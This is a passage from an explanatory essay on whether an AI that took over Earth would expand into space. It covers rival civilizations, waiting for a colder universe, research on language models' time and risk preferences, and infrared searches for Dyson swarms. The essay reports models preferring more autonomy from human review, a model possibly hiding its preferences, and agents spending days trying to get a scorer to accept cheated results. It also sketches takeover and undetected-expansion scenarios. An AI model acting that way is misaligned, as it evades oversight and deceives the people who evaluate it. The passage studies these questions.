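If both started at the same time, the boundary would be a flat plane halfway between them. A head start bends it around the latecomer. Suppose the first civilization's domain already has a radius of H when the second one starts. They reach a point together if it is H farther from the first civilization's home than from the second's:

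r₁ − r₂ = H.

These points form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that opens away from the first civilization. The latecomer gets the inside of the bowl, out to the distance where cosmic expansion stops it.

In one of Olson's cases, the latecomer launches as soon as it sees the first civilization begin to expand, three billion light years away. The light has taken about 2.7 billion years to arrive. By then the rival's frontier, moving at 60% of light speed, has covered 1.8 billion light years. The two split the remaining 1.2 billion and meet halfway, 0.6 billion light years from the latecomer's home. The table applies Olson's formula at several speeds, with volume measured in cubes one billion light years across.

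| Speed of both, as a share of light speed | Latecomer's volume without a rival | With the rival | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 527 | 290 | 55% |
| 60% | 4,210 | 1,150 | 27% |
| 75% | 8,230 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 14,200 | 913 | 6% |
| 99% | 18,900 | 120 | 0.6% |

Faster engines help the latecomer only up to about 75% of light speed. Beyond that, the latecomer loses more to the rival's head start than it gains from the extra speed. The rival's distance makes surprisingly little difference. At most speeds, the volume left to the latecomer differs by no more than a factor of about two between a rival just outside its own supercluster and one eight billion light years away.

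With two visible rivals, the latecomer could run into one of them whichever way it expands. If both rivals are three billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens when all three expand at the same speed and that speed is above about 76% of light speed. If the rivals are on opposite sides of the sky, it happens above 29%.

Even so, a rival this far away gives an AI little reason to hurry. With no rival, a million years of delay loses about 0.02% of the reachable volume. In the three-billion-light-year case, the formula gives a loss of about 0.06% at 60% of light speed and 0.3% at 90%. The AI could still spend thousands of years testing its probes. A rival 10,000 light years away in the Milky Way would give it more reason to hurry, because at a tenth of light speed the rival's frontier would reach the Sun within 100,000 years.

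The AI might have little warning of the fastest rivals, so it couldn't be sure from an empty sky that none were coming. At 99% of light speed, a frontier from three billion light years away would arrive only about 30 million years after the first light from its launch.

At the border, the two sides might also fight or merge. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a defender could make invasion pointless by threatening to destroy whatever the invader came for. This would deter a rival that wanted resources, but not one that wanted to stop the defender from using them. For example, a civilization devoted to preventing suffering might still invade one that planned to create a great deal of it.

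### Reasons not to attract attention

Expansion could also provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent. People call this reasoning the dark forest, after a novel by Liu Cixin that compares civilizations to hunters who shoot whatever they find. Naudé applies it to AI because he expects any advanced civilization we might meet to be an AI. He assumes that nobody can be certain of a distant civilization's intentions, and that a weaker civilization might overtake a stronger one through a burst of technological progress.

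In Naudé's game, Earth chooses whether to broadcast its existence. A hidden neighbour that picks up the signal can reply, stay silent or strike. The neighbour gains only by striking, which removes a possible future threat, so it strikes. Earth can foresee this and should therefore keep quiet.

The payoffs largely guarantee this result, because contact brings no benefits and a strike always works. Ignoring everything else, striking makes sense only if the chance that survivors or witnesses destroy the neighbour in return is smaller than the chance that Earth eventually destroys it if it doesn't strike. In the game the chance of retaliation is zero, although Naudé says that a civilization would worry about revealing its position by attacking. Game theorists are still working on the problem, for instance in *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026).

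An AI spread over a thousand stars would be much harder to destroy in one strike, which raises b. The dark forest is therefore an argument for hiding, but only sometimes for staying home. An AI that stayed local could still reveal itself by building a Dyson swarm. Earth itself could also attract attention, because its atmosphere has contained oxygen, a possible sign of life, for about two billion years. To hide, the AI would have to use little energy and perhaps leave Earth. Ivliev's idea of quiet expansion, in which autonomous machines spread without conspicuous energy use, might be safer than being easily visible, whether at home or across many stars.

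But a strike might come before the AI had spread far enough to survive it. Naudé cites a warning by Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman that humanity should avoid appearing to expand rapidly, because another civilization might attack before humanity became a threat. This risk would matter most to an AI with neighbours close enough to notice its first launches and respond within a few centuries.

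Naudé adds that all this may project human habits onto machines. He cites Gale and colleagues, who suggest that superintelligences might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another. But an AI would still have to consider that a neighbour might be an exception.

An existing power might also restrain a newcomer without attacking it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, such as galactic civilizations, superintelligences or the operators of a simulation. He thinks a host probably exists and may have norms that a new superintelligence would have selfish reasons to follow. Even a host too far away to reach the AI could predict its behaviour and reward it by promoting its goals elsewhere. For example, a host might make paperclips in its own territory only if it predicted that a paperclip maximizer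 near the Sun would leave some stars alone. Rewards elsewhere would not motivate an AI that cared only about one button on Earth. A new superintelligence would also have to guess the host's norms, which might permit or even favour expansion.

### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible might have a reason to delay using its resources. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

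E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Physicists call this Landauer's limit. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to clear memory and correct errors.

The radiation that fills space is about 3 kelvin today and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to stop cooling at 2.67×10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation associated with the universe's accelerating expansion.

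| Temperature | Reached in | Energy per erased bit | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | Today | 2.9×10⁻²³ J | 3.5×10²² |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 270 billion years | 9.6×10⁻³² J | 1.0×10³¹ |
| 2.67×10⁻³⁰ K | 1.4 trillion years | 2.6×10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9×10⁵² |

Waiting for the final temperature would multiply the number of erasures by about 10³⁰. The middle row's 300-million-fold gain is more realistic, because quantum effects, rather than heat, would limit error correction below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin.

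Sandberg and colleagues call this strategy aestivation, the term for an animal's sleep through a hot season, and suggest it may be why nobody sees aliens. If the 10³⁰ figure is right, the mass of Earth alone could eventually power more computation than burning the observable universe would today. An AI that had an enormous but finite calculation to run could therefore stay local and wait. Sandberg and colleagues consider waiting risky because expanding civilizations may exist.

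Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the AI has nothing to gain yet by waiting. As they read it, the case for waiting assumes that the computer has to dump its waste heat into the radiation that fills space. Landauer's limit doesn't require this, and the computer could use objects it controls instead. An engine that runs on heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can power the work of erasing bits and pass the resulting disorder to the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The total number of erasures depends on how far the objects started from equilibrium, not on the temperature of deep space.

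The universe is still full of hot and cold objects. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting pays only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all such differences. At that point, everything it holds has one temperature, T₀, and the only remaining difference is with the surrounding radiation at temperature T. The number of erasures left is then proportional to

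T₀/T − 1 − ln(T₀/T).

This comes to 6.7 if T₀ is ten times T, and 94 if it is a hundred times T. A civilization that kept using each small drop in temperature as it happened would gain almost nothing from the later cooling, so at that stage it would do better to wait. Even then, it could enclose some of the radiation in a container and use it as another controlled object, for as long as it could find matter for the walls.

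Bennett and colleagues seem right about the physics, though they caution that their model leaves out much of real cosmology. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized the original argument fairly. But their objection strengthens the case for taking resources early, since it gives an AI a reason to control even cold, inert matter.

In both accounts, the AI secures resources before it waits. If it stayed in the solar system until the cosmic background cooled to 10⁻⁸ kelvin, everything beyond the Local Group would have moved out of reach. It would also need to guard its territory. Sandberg and colleagues imagine machines that stay active to do this and to stop younger civilizations from launching self-replicating probes. An AI that needed all its matter in one place would also have to start moving it early. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization could collect about 2,700 times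 the mass of its home supercluster before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach, or roughly a hundredth of that if it couldn't use diffuse gas and dark matter as fuel.

### Which goals rivalry would affect

Rivals matter most to an AI that wants something to last forever. The button-presser has little use for a distant galaxy, but it can't ignore even a small chance each year that somebody arrives and destroys the button. If territory makes defence easier, rivalry could lead an AI that would otherwise stay mostly local to settle the galaxy. An AI that only wanted a theorem proved by next year could ignore rivals, because none could arrive from another star in time unless already on its way.

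An AI's response to rivals depends as much on its patience as on its goal. An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year would give almost no weight to an attack 2.5 million years from now (a factor of e^(−25,000)), but it would still prepare for a rival whose fleet was 20 years away.

A paperclip maximizer would expand with or without rivals. Rivals would give it a reason to start sooner and perhaps to bargain over the boundary between their territories. They might also make it use some of its matter for defences instead of paperclips.

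An AI may also care little about who achieves its goal. If it wants the decimals of pi computed by anybody, it has no reason to race for stars that a rival will use to compute them anyway. But an AI that strongly dislikes what a rival might make, such as the one with an aversion to red paperclips, does have a reason to race.

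## What present AI systems show about such goals

How an AI would respond to distance, risk and rivals depends on the goals it learns in training. Researchers can't yet study a superintelligence, but they have begun to measure the preferences of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They ask models to choose between money now and more money later, or between a safe payment and a gamble. They also check whether models try to acquire resources without being asked.

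### Goals that outlast an episode

Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for doing tasks well. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines an episode roughly as the period that training "actively punishes" the model for not optimizing. Suppose a model has eight hours to write a program, and a grader scores the program at the end. The model loses reward, and training corrects it, if it neglects the seventh hour, but not if it neglects what happens to the program next year. Training therefore directly pushes it to care only about the eight hours. An episode can be longer than the task. If the reward for a conversation depended on whether the user came back a week later, the episode would include that week.

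A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the episode ends. Training doesn't push directly towards such goals, but Carlsmith explains how it could still favour one. Suppose a company wants an AI that maximizes long-term profit, and rewards it every day for actions that look good for long-term profit. An AI whose only goal is the daily reward has to work out what its overseers will approve of, while an AI whose goal is long-term profit only has to find the best actions. If the overseers are good enough judges, the AI with the long-term goal could earn more reward, even though all the reward arrives within a day.

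A model might also learn a long-term goal because nothing in training rules it out. For example, the goal of making a user's project succeed could have no time limit, or it could apply only until the training episode ends. Both versions lead to the same behaviour during training, so they earn the same reward. The text that models first learn to imitate may also influence which version they learn, since most of it was written by people with long-term goals.

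Training on longer tasks directly rewards planning further ahead. A model working on a month-long project has to accept losses in the first week for gains in the fourth. But light from the Sun takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star, so even a year-long episode would end before a probe could arrive. Training would not directly reward launching one unless graders scored plans on their predicted effects over decades. Otherwise, a wish to settle other stars would have to come from a goal that extended well beyond the episodes that produced it.

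### Money now or money later

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, consisting of 27 choices between a small payment soon and a larger one later. The answers yield a daily hyperbolic discount rate, which was about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models. At these rates, a payment loses half its value after about 77 days for people and after more than 200 days for the models.

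That makes the models more patient than people, but it is little evidence of how they would value a journey to another star. An AI that discounts hyperbolically and halves the value of a payment after 200 days gives an outcome 20 years away a weight of about 0.03. With exponential discounting and the same 200-day halving, the weight is about 10⁻¹¹. If success were worth a million times what the launch used up, only the hyperbolic AI would benefit from launching. Predicting what a model would do therefore requires knowing how it discounts over long delays, and many models may not discount in a regular way. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose.

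The prompt also affects the answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later payments when the prompt was future-oriented. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made a four-billion-parameter model more impatient and an eight-billion-parameter model more patient. In some tests, models also choose for someone else. In *EconEvals* (2025), they choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after up to five years, so a patient answer might just be the model's idea of good advice.

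Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can act on a stated deadline. They gave 30 models 960 prompts that offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger payment about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Without a deadline, its preference stayed stable when the order changed. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time, though the smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

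A short-sighted choice can come from poor planning rather than impatience, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two separately. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or 3 points after three steps. If it multiplies the value of a reward by 0.6 for each step of delay, the later reward is worth only about 0.65 points to it, so it takes the 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead also takes the 1, because it never considers the 3. Greater intelligence would lead the second agent to wait, but might not change the first agent's choice. A superintelligence might therefore act far more patiently than its predecessors did, even if training never changed what it valued.

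### Gambles over money and computing power

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with equal chances of a low or high payoff. In one series, the low payoff was 50% of the gamble's expected value and the high payoff was 150%. They raised the expected value from $10 to $10 million and recorded how much of it each model would give up for certainty.

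| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

Logarithmic utility, for comparison, has no ceiling. An agent with this utility and no other wealth would accept a certain payment of √(0.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.87 of the gamble's expected value, so it would give up 13% at any stake. An agent's utility has a ceiling if the agent keeps giving up clearly more than 13% as the stakes rise without limit, and has none if the share stays clearly below 13%. At $10 million, Sonnet 5 gives up well over 13%, Opus 5 and Gemini give up slightly more than 13%, and the others give up less.

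But we can't infer from these results how the curves would continue for an AI that owned the Sun, because at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, $10 million buys only as much energy as the Sun gives off in a trillionth of a second. Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that a model may choose cautiously because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for more of the good. The difference matters for expansion, since an AI that only disliked risk would still want a second star if it could get one safely.

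The paper tested how stable the models' choices were, using a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing. It tried 37 rewordings that kept the same information and 31 additions that should not have mattered, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their choices. Opus 5 was much less stable, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly says the opposite. The sure payment at which Opus 5 switched away from the gamble moved by nearly 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or one at a time.

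The stability of the other models may not reflect a settled attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest. Older models usually calculated it correctly too, but were more likely to choose a different option because of details of the situation. A model that always chooses the highest expected value will appear to maximize whatever the question counts, whether or not that is its goal.

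In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when choosing between investments. The models had to answer with a single token and no reasoning, which may have made them seem more cautious. Early OpenAI models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests were also more cautious when they had to answer without explaining themselves. Buchanan and Foster's models ranked the investments consistently, but the strength of a preference could change when an option moved to another position or when the menu included an obviously worse one.

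Fewer tests go beyond a menu of bets. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses tasks in navigation, medical triage and finance, and reports attitudes that differ between models but are consistent within each one. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained preference carried over into action. Following Forethought's proposal to make AIs risk-averse, they trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave like a character whose utility has a ceiling. In one test, a model had to use a software tool to act on its preference. Averaged over this and three other unfamiliar formats, the best-trained version of each Qwen model chose the action that fitted the target in at least 90% of cases. In the Gemma models, the caution also carried over strongly from money to hours of computing time, but one of them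 became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted.

As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate reward, which would make a long journey less attractive if the preference were genuine. Their answers to questions about seeking wealth hardly changed, so a model can learn to avoid risky bets without becoming less interested in gaining wealth. This fits the earlier calculation that an AI with bounded utility might still launch a probe that used almost none of its resources.

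### Taking more than a task needs

Researchers could test directly for resource-seeking by giving an agent a task with known requirements, leaving extra money or computers within reach, and checking whether the agent takes them. The instructions would have to make clear that the extra resources are off limits, since otherwise the agent might assume it was allowed to use them.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) instead uses written scenarios to test versions of the open model OLMo-3 saved at different points in its training. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of goals that nobody requested, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. One deception scenario gives the AI the goal of ensuring "maximum positive impact" at a climate conference. A scenario like this provides little evidence about whether training produces satiable goals, because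 the prompt supplies an open-ended one.

Some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios offer the model more computing power, energy, data or autonomy without mentioning any task that requires it. In one, the AI chooses between making a fixed share of its decisions without human review and taking a gamble that lets it make either 80% or 10% of them independently. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble averaged 45% and preferred it to a guaranteed 34%. Both treated autonomy as something to maximize, without addressing what it was for. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14% over the gamble, and its stated reason was that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake.

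Its successor, Opus 5.5, often declined to answer. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A refusal rate that depends so much on the order of the options is hardly a sign of what the model wants.

Asking models directly does not give much better evidence. When Mallen of Redwood Research asked Claude Opus 4.6 about preferences that would be easy to satisfy, a summary of its reasoning included a denial that it secretly wanted "a number to go up". He took this as a sign that the model saw such preferences as unwelcome. If so, it had a reason to deny having them.

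Behaviour outside a questionnaire can mislead in another way, because an agent may go to great lengths for a narrow goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an outside evaluator, of the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. It found that the agents had spent days trying to get their evaluation's scorer to accept cheated results. We therefore can't infer from the scale of an AI's actions that its goal is open-ended. An AI might take over Earth for the sake of a score and then have little reason to expand into space.

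### How far the evidence reaches

None of these systems is a superintelligence, and their present preferences are easy to change. Buchanan and Foster used further training to set an open model's attitude to risk to a chosen level. Rios-Sialer and colleagues more than tripled the odds that Qwen3-4B chose a long-term option by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. Preferences have also shifted between model generations. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 would accept a sure 7.6 tokens in place of a gamble worth 10 on average, while GPT-5.6 required about 9.5, which they treat as risk-neutral.

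Reflection could change an AI's goals too. A model whose choices depend on the order of the options doesn't have one definite preference for its successors to inherit. A more capable system might notice the inconsistency and settle on a single rule, but we can't tell from present results which one. It could decide that more is always better, as the newer models' arithmetic might suggest, or that it has no use for more than its work requires.

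No experiment has tested whether an AI would expand through space. Researchers could ask a model whether it would launch probes, but its answer might reflect science fiction more than its goals. Experiments on released models also study the wrong systems, because companies release models that seem to behave acceptably, whereas an AI that had taken over Earth would be one whose training had gone badly wrong. Its goals might have little in common with those of released models.

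## The heat that large-scale energy use gives off

Besides studying today's models, researchers can look for machines that have already spread elsewhere in the universe. Such machines might send no signals, but they would give off heat if they used a large share of a star's or galaxy's light.

Energy doesn't disappear when a machine uses it. A factory that bends wire into paperclips warms the wire and its own motors, and a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. The AI's goal determines what the energy does in between, but not how much comes out. For any collector of starlight,

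waste heat = captured starlight + energy from other sources − energy stored − energy beamed away.

Ordinary energy storage fills up quickly. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, notes that batteries can hold only about one electronvolt per atom. At that density, a battery with as many atoms as Jupiter would hold 15 years of the Sun's output, and one with as many atoms as the Sun would hold 16,000 years. Once the battery was full, the AI would have to release energy as fast as it captured it.

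### The temperature of a swarm

Each square metre of a perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸. A complete Dyson swarm of radius r around a star of luminosity L has to radiate everything the star puts out, so

L = 4πr²σT⁴, or T = (L ÷ 4πr²σ)^¼.

At Earth's distance from the Sun, 1 astronomical unit (AU), L ÷ 4πr² is 1,361 watts per square metre. Dividing by σ and taking the fourth root gives a temperature of 394 kelvin, a little hotter than boiling water. The radiation peaks at a wavelength of 2,898 ÷ T micrometres, or 7.4 micrometres at this temperature, which is in the mid-infrared.

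| Temperature | Radius around the Sun | Area, compared with 1 AU | Peak wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 K | 0.43 AU | 0.19 | 4.8 micrometres |
| 394 K | 1 AU | 1 | 7.4 micrometres |
| 100 K | 15.5 AU | 240 | 29 micrometres |
| 30 K | 172 AU | 30,000 | 97 micrometres |
| 3 K | 30,000 AU | 900 million | 970 micrometres |

The last row allows for the 2.7 K background radiation of space, which would also warm the swarm. The formula gives the temperature of a complete swarm's outer surface. Flat panels in a sparse swarm could radiate freely from both faces, and at Earth's distance from the Sun they would settle at about 331 K.

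Most AIs would gain little from a colder swarm. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the energy it receives into work, and sunlight has a temperature of about 5,800 K. Cooling the swarm from 394 K to 100 K would therefore yield only about 5% more work, and would require 240 times the area. An AI whose computers ran close to the Landauer limit would gain more, because it could erase about four times as many bits with the same light.

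### What a distant observer would see

The covering fraction, f, is the share of a star's or galaxy's light that collectors intercept. If the total light output is L, the visible light falls to (1 − f)L and the collectors give off fL as infrared. The table shows the effect for a star like the Sun with collectors at 394 K, treating both as ideal radiators.

| Covering fraction | Visible light, compared with the bare star | Light at 12 micrometres, compared with the bare star |
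|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6 times |
| 10% | 90% | 54 times |
| 50% | 50% | 270 times |
| 100% | None | 530 times |

The infrared brightness changes so much because a bare star emits very little at 12 micrometres. An astronomer would probably miss a 1% dimming but would almost certainly notice a star six times too bright in the mid-infrared.

The contrast is weaker for a whole galaxy. According to Lacki, natural dust in a galaxy like the Milky Way absorbs about half of the ultraviolet and visible starlight. But this dust is typically at about 20 K, so it glows mostly in the far infrared, near 145 micrometres. Swarms at a few hundred kelvin would stand out at shorter wavelengths. If every star in the Milky Way had one, the galaxy would be invisible to the eye, but a mid-infrared telescope would still show a disc and a central bulge, apparently made of large, cold stars.

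The best wavelength for detecting waste heat depends on its temperature. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, found that the infrared space telescope WISE gives the tightest limits with its 22-micrometre band below about 200 K and with its 12-micrometre band above about 300 K.

### What else looks like this

Many natural objects turn visible light into infrared.

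- Old stars can shed thick shells of dust. The carbon star CW Leo is one of the brightest objects in the mid-infrared sky because its shells hide it almost completely.
- Young stars often have discs of dust and gas left over from their formation.
- In a starburst galaxy, large numbers of new stars heat the dust around them.
- In an active galactic nucleus, matter falling towards a giant black hole shines brightly and heats nearby dust.
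- A dusty background galaxy can lie behind an ordinary star. Infrared images are often too blurred to separate the two, so the star seems to have the excess. If this happened to one star in 100,000, a survey of five million stars would turn up 50 false candidates.

Astronomers can rule out many of these with other observations. Young stars tend to be near the clouds they formed in, silicate dust leaves a broad feature near 10 micrometres, and a sharper image can reveal a background galaxy. Starbursts also emit radio waves from hot gas and fast-moving electrons. Lacki suggests comparing a galaxy's dust with its gas. Artificial dust made of tiny antennas would absorb far more light than natural dust of the same mass, so the galaxy would seem to contain far too much dust for its gas.

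Infrared colour alone is often not enough to identify an engineered galaxy. Huang and colleagues point out that such a galaxy would have much the same colours as a starburst or an active nucleus, so the standard filters for removing those would remove it too.

### Ways to expand unseen

An AI could spread widely through the galaxy while using little of its starlight. With 1% of the Milky Way's starlight, it would have the output of about 650 million Suns, and it would give off less heat than the roughly 2% of starlight that Huang and colleagues could rule out in a typical nearby galaxy. It could even enclose most of the stars. Lacki estimates that stars brighter than the Sun produce about 97% of the galaxy's light, so complete swarms around all the others would intercept only about 3%.

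Building a shell around a brighter star also takes more material. Around a red giant, a shell at a comfortable temperature that weighed as much per square meter as a building's wall could take a thousand Jupiters' worth of material, about the mass of the star itself. Thin collectors would avoid this problem. An AI with a satiable goal might not need the other 97% of the light, but a paperclip maximizer that left it uncollected would give up nearly all of its available power.

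Very cold radiators help less than they seem to, because they change the wavelength of the heat but not the total power. Lacki considers the extreme case, a "blackbox", which is a screen about 33,000 light years in radius around an entire galaxy. Around the Milky Way, the screen would be at about 4.5 K. Thin wire antennas could make it opaque with only a few milligrams of metal per square metre. A screen of magnesium antennas would weigh about two million Suns, but collecting the metal would mean sifting three billion solar masses of gas, nearly half of what the galaxy has. Ideal carbon nanotubes would bring this down to 30 million solar masses.

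A blackbox would glow in microwaves, which the Planck satellite mapped across the whole sky. Lacki took the sources that Planck had detected at both 100 and 217 gigahertz and kept those whose brightness changed with frequency roughly as a blackbox's would. Nine sources passed, and eight of them were known objects: four galaxies, two dust clouds, a star cluster and CW Leo. He could not firmly identify the ninth, but Planck had not detected it at 143 gigahertz, where a blackbox would have been brighter.

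Lacki concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than one galaxy in 810,000 is a blackbox, or one in 166,000 using a more cautious selection. The limit weakens to about one in 30,000 if the screen absorbs only a tenth of the light passing through it, and to one in 800 if it absorbs a hundredth. A blackbox would be harder to detect at temperatures of tens of kelvin, because natural dust glows at the same wavelengths. When he wrote, astronomers had also neglected swarms hotter than 600 K in their searches.

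To cut its waste heat a hundredfold through storage, an AI would have to store 99% of the energy it captured. Antimatter could hold that much, since a billion years of the Sun's output, stored as equal amounts of matter and antimatter, would have a mass of only about 22 Earths. But if the conversion were 90% efficient, the other 10% would still come out as heat. An AI that wanted to save energy might do better to take the star apart, since hydrogen that never fuses gives off no light to capture. Lifting all the Sun's gas out of its gravity would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in tens of millions of years.

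If the AI beams energy away, it can't also use that energy at home, and the distant machine that receives the beam will heat up instead. The AI could aim its waste heat away from likely observers, but at a given temperature, confining the heat to 1% of the sky takes about 100 times as much radiating area, and anyone in that 1% would see a much brighter source.

An AI that ran on fusion reactors, or on matter falling into black holes, would not block any starlight, so a search for missing starlight would not find it. But the heat it gave off would add to the galaxy's normal output.

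Black holes could also absorb waste heat, because they are far colder than the background radiation, but their size limits how much. By Lacki's figures, a black hole of 100 million solar masses could absorb only about 3×10¹⁸ watts of radiation at the background temperature, roughly 20 times the sunlight that strikes Earth. At 300 K, it could absorb about the output of one Sun, which is still negligible for an AI that uses a galaxy's energy.

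Finally, the collectors might not last. A collector on a randomly tilted orbit at Earth's distance passes through the rest of the swarm twice a year, and each time its chance of hitting another collector is roughly the fraction of the Sun that the swarm covers. Without steering, the average collector in a swarm that covered 10% of the Sun would last about five years. Lacki estimates that a galaxy-sized cloud of antennas would survive a few hundred thousand years without repair. If every galaxy had hosted one such cloud at some random time in the past ten billion years, only about one in 30,000 would have one now. But an AI that still wanted the energy would make repairs, so short collector lifetimes would mainly keep us from detecting AIs that had failed or moved on.

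### Two arguments that expansion would be quiet

Ivliev expects advanced machines to spread through the galaxy with little waste heat. By his figures, they would have between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. He calculates the energy needed to launch the probes, but not the energy the outposts would use once established. For that stage, he lists features such as small seed packages, long hibernation and limits on copying, and says that a civilization "can operate at low power." His expectation of low energy use therefore rests on an assumption about the machines' aims.

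If a billion outposts each used a gigawatt, their heat would be about four parts in 10²⁰ of the Milky Way's light, and nobody could detect it from another galaxy. But an outpost that started at a gigawatt and doubled its power use every ten years would match the Sun's total output in less than 600 years. For the expansion to go unnoticed, nearly every outpost would have to limit its growth for millions of years.

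Ivliev argues that a backup is worth making whenever pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster at home, V is the value of what the backup would preserve and c is the cost of the backup. This is a good reason to send a few probes, but not to leave the rest of a star's energy unused once a probe is there. Most of the motives he lists, such as preserving knowledge and studying living planets, take few resources to satisfy, so his account fits an AI with satiable goals much better than it fits a paperclip maximizer.

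He also argues that civilizations differ too much in their values for all of them to refuse to expand. The same argument applies to staying quiet, because a single lineage that chose to use more energy could become visible. He thinks nobody has found such machines because civilizations able to build them probably never arose close enough to reach the solar system, so his explanation doesn't depend on the machines staying quiet.

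De Visscher's *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) does rely on it. He ran simulations of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the chance that life develops. In his main case, AI dominated the Milky Way in 48% of runs, biological intelligence did in 16%, and the galaxy had neither in 36%. Part of this result comes from his rule that AI dominates wherever both exist.

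The simulations don't model energy use. The claim that AI would leave no footprint appears only in the discussion, which De Visscher calls "speculative at best". He proposes that AIs would operate in a diffuse way and avoid detectable signs of intelligence because these waste resources. This is reasonable for radio signals, since a well-aimed transmitter spills little power, but not for heat, because a more efficient machine does more with each joule and still releases it afterwards. An AI that avoided waste would also have a reason to capture starlight that would otherwise escape into space. De Visscher also expects these AIs to keep increasing their own intelligence, which would probably take more energy over time. Spreading the machines out would make them colder, but they would give off just as much heat in total.

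## What infrared searches have found

If an AI built a complete Dyson swarm around the Sun and never left, an astronomer in another galaxy would probably not notice. In *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) estimate that a swarm around the Sun alone would be about ten times too faint for their method to detect from the Large Magellanic Cloud. An astronomer there could be confident of a detection only after machines had enclosed the equivalent of every star within roughly 16 to 33 light years of the Sun.

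Searches of whole galaxies can therefore reveal only AIs that expand. To find one that stayed local, astronomers have to examine the Milky Way's stars one at a time.

### Sorting galaxies by colour

In 2015 Griffith and colleagues, part of the same Ĝ programme as Wright and colleagues, searched about 100,000 galaxies and other extended objects in the WISE satellite's catalogue. They selected objects by infrared colour, which compares brightness at two wavelengths, and kept only those that could be turning at least a quarter of their starlight into waste heat. They found some galaxies unusually bright in the mid-infrared, including a group of red spirals that form few new stars.

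Curtis and colleagues added the heat of hypothetical swarms at 300 kelvin to 129 real galaxies. Even when the swarms captured half the starlight, the galaxies' colours still overlapped with those of natural galaxies full of warm dust. Searches that relied on colour could therefore set useful limits only on swarms that captured more than about 50 to 80% of a galaxy's light.

### Capping the heat of 19,617 galaxies

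Huang and colleagues, who published their limits in January 2026, started with about 22,400 nearby galaxies of known distance. They removed any with flawed WISE data or the infrared colours of a starburst or an active nucleus. The remaining 19,617 are typically about 280 million light years away.

For each galaxy, they took the brightness at 12 and 22 micrometres, added three times the measurement error, and assumed that all of this light was waste heat at a single temperature. They calculated the total power a source at that temperature would need to emit to match the brightness at each wavelength, and used the lower result as a cap. The galaxy's waste heat at that temperature should not exceed this cap, though most of the light probably comes from stars and dust. The table gives the caps as a share of the starlight from a galaxy like the Milky Way, which they put at 30 billion times the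 Sun's output.

| Temperature of the swarms | Half of the galaxies have caps below | 95% have caps below | 99% have caps below |
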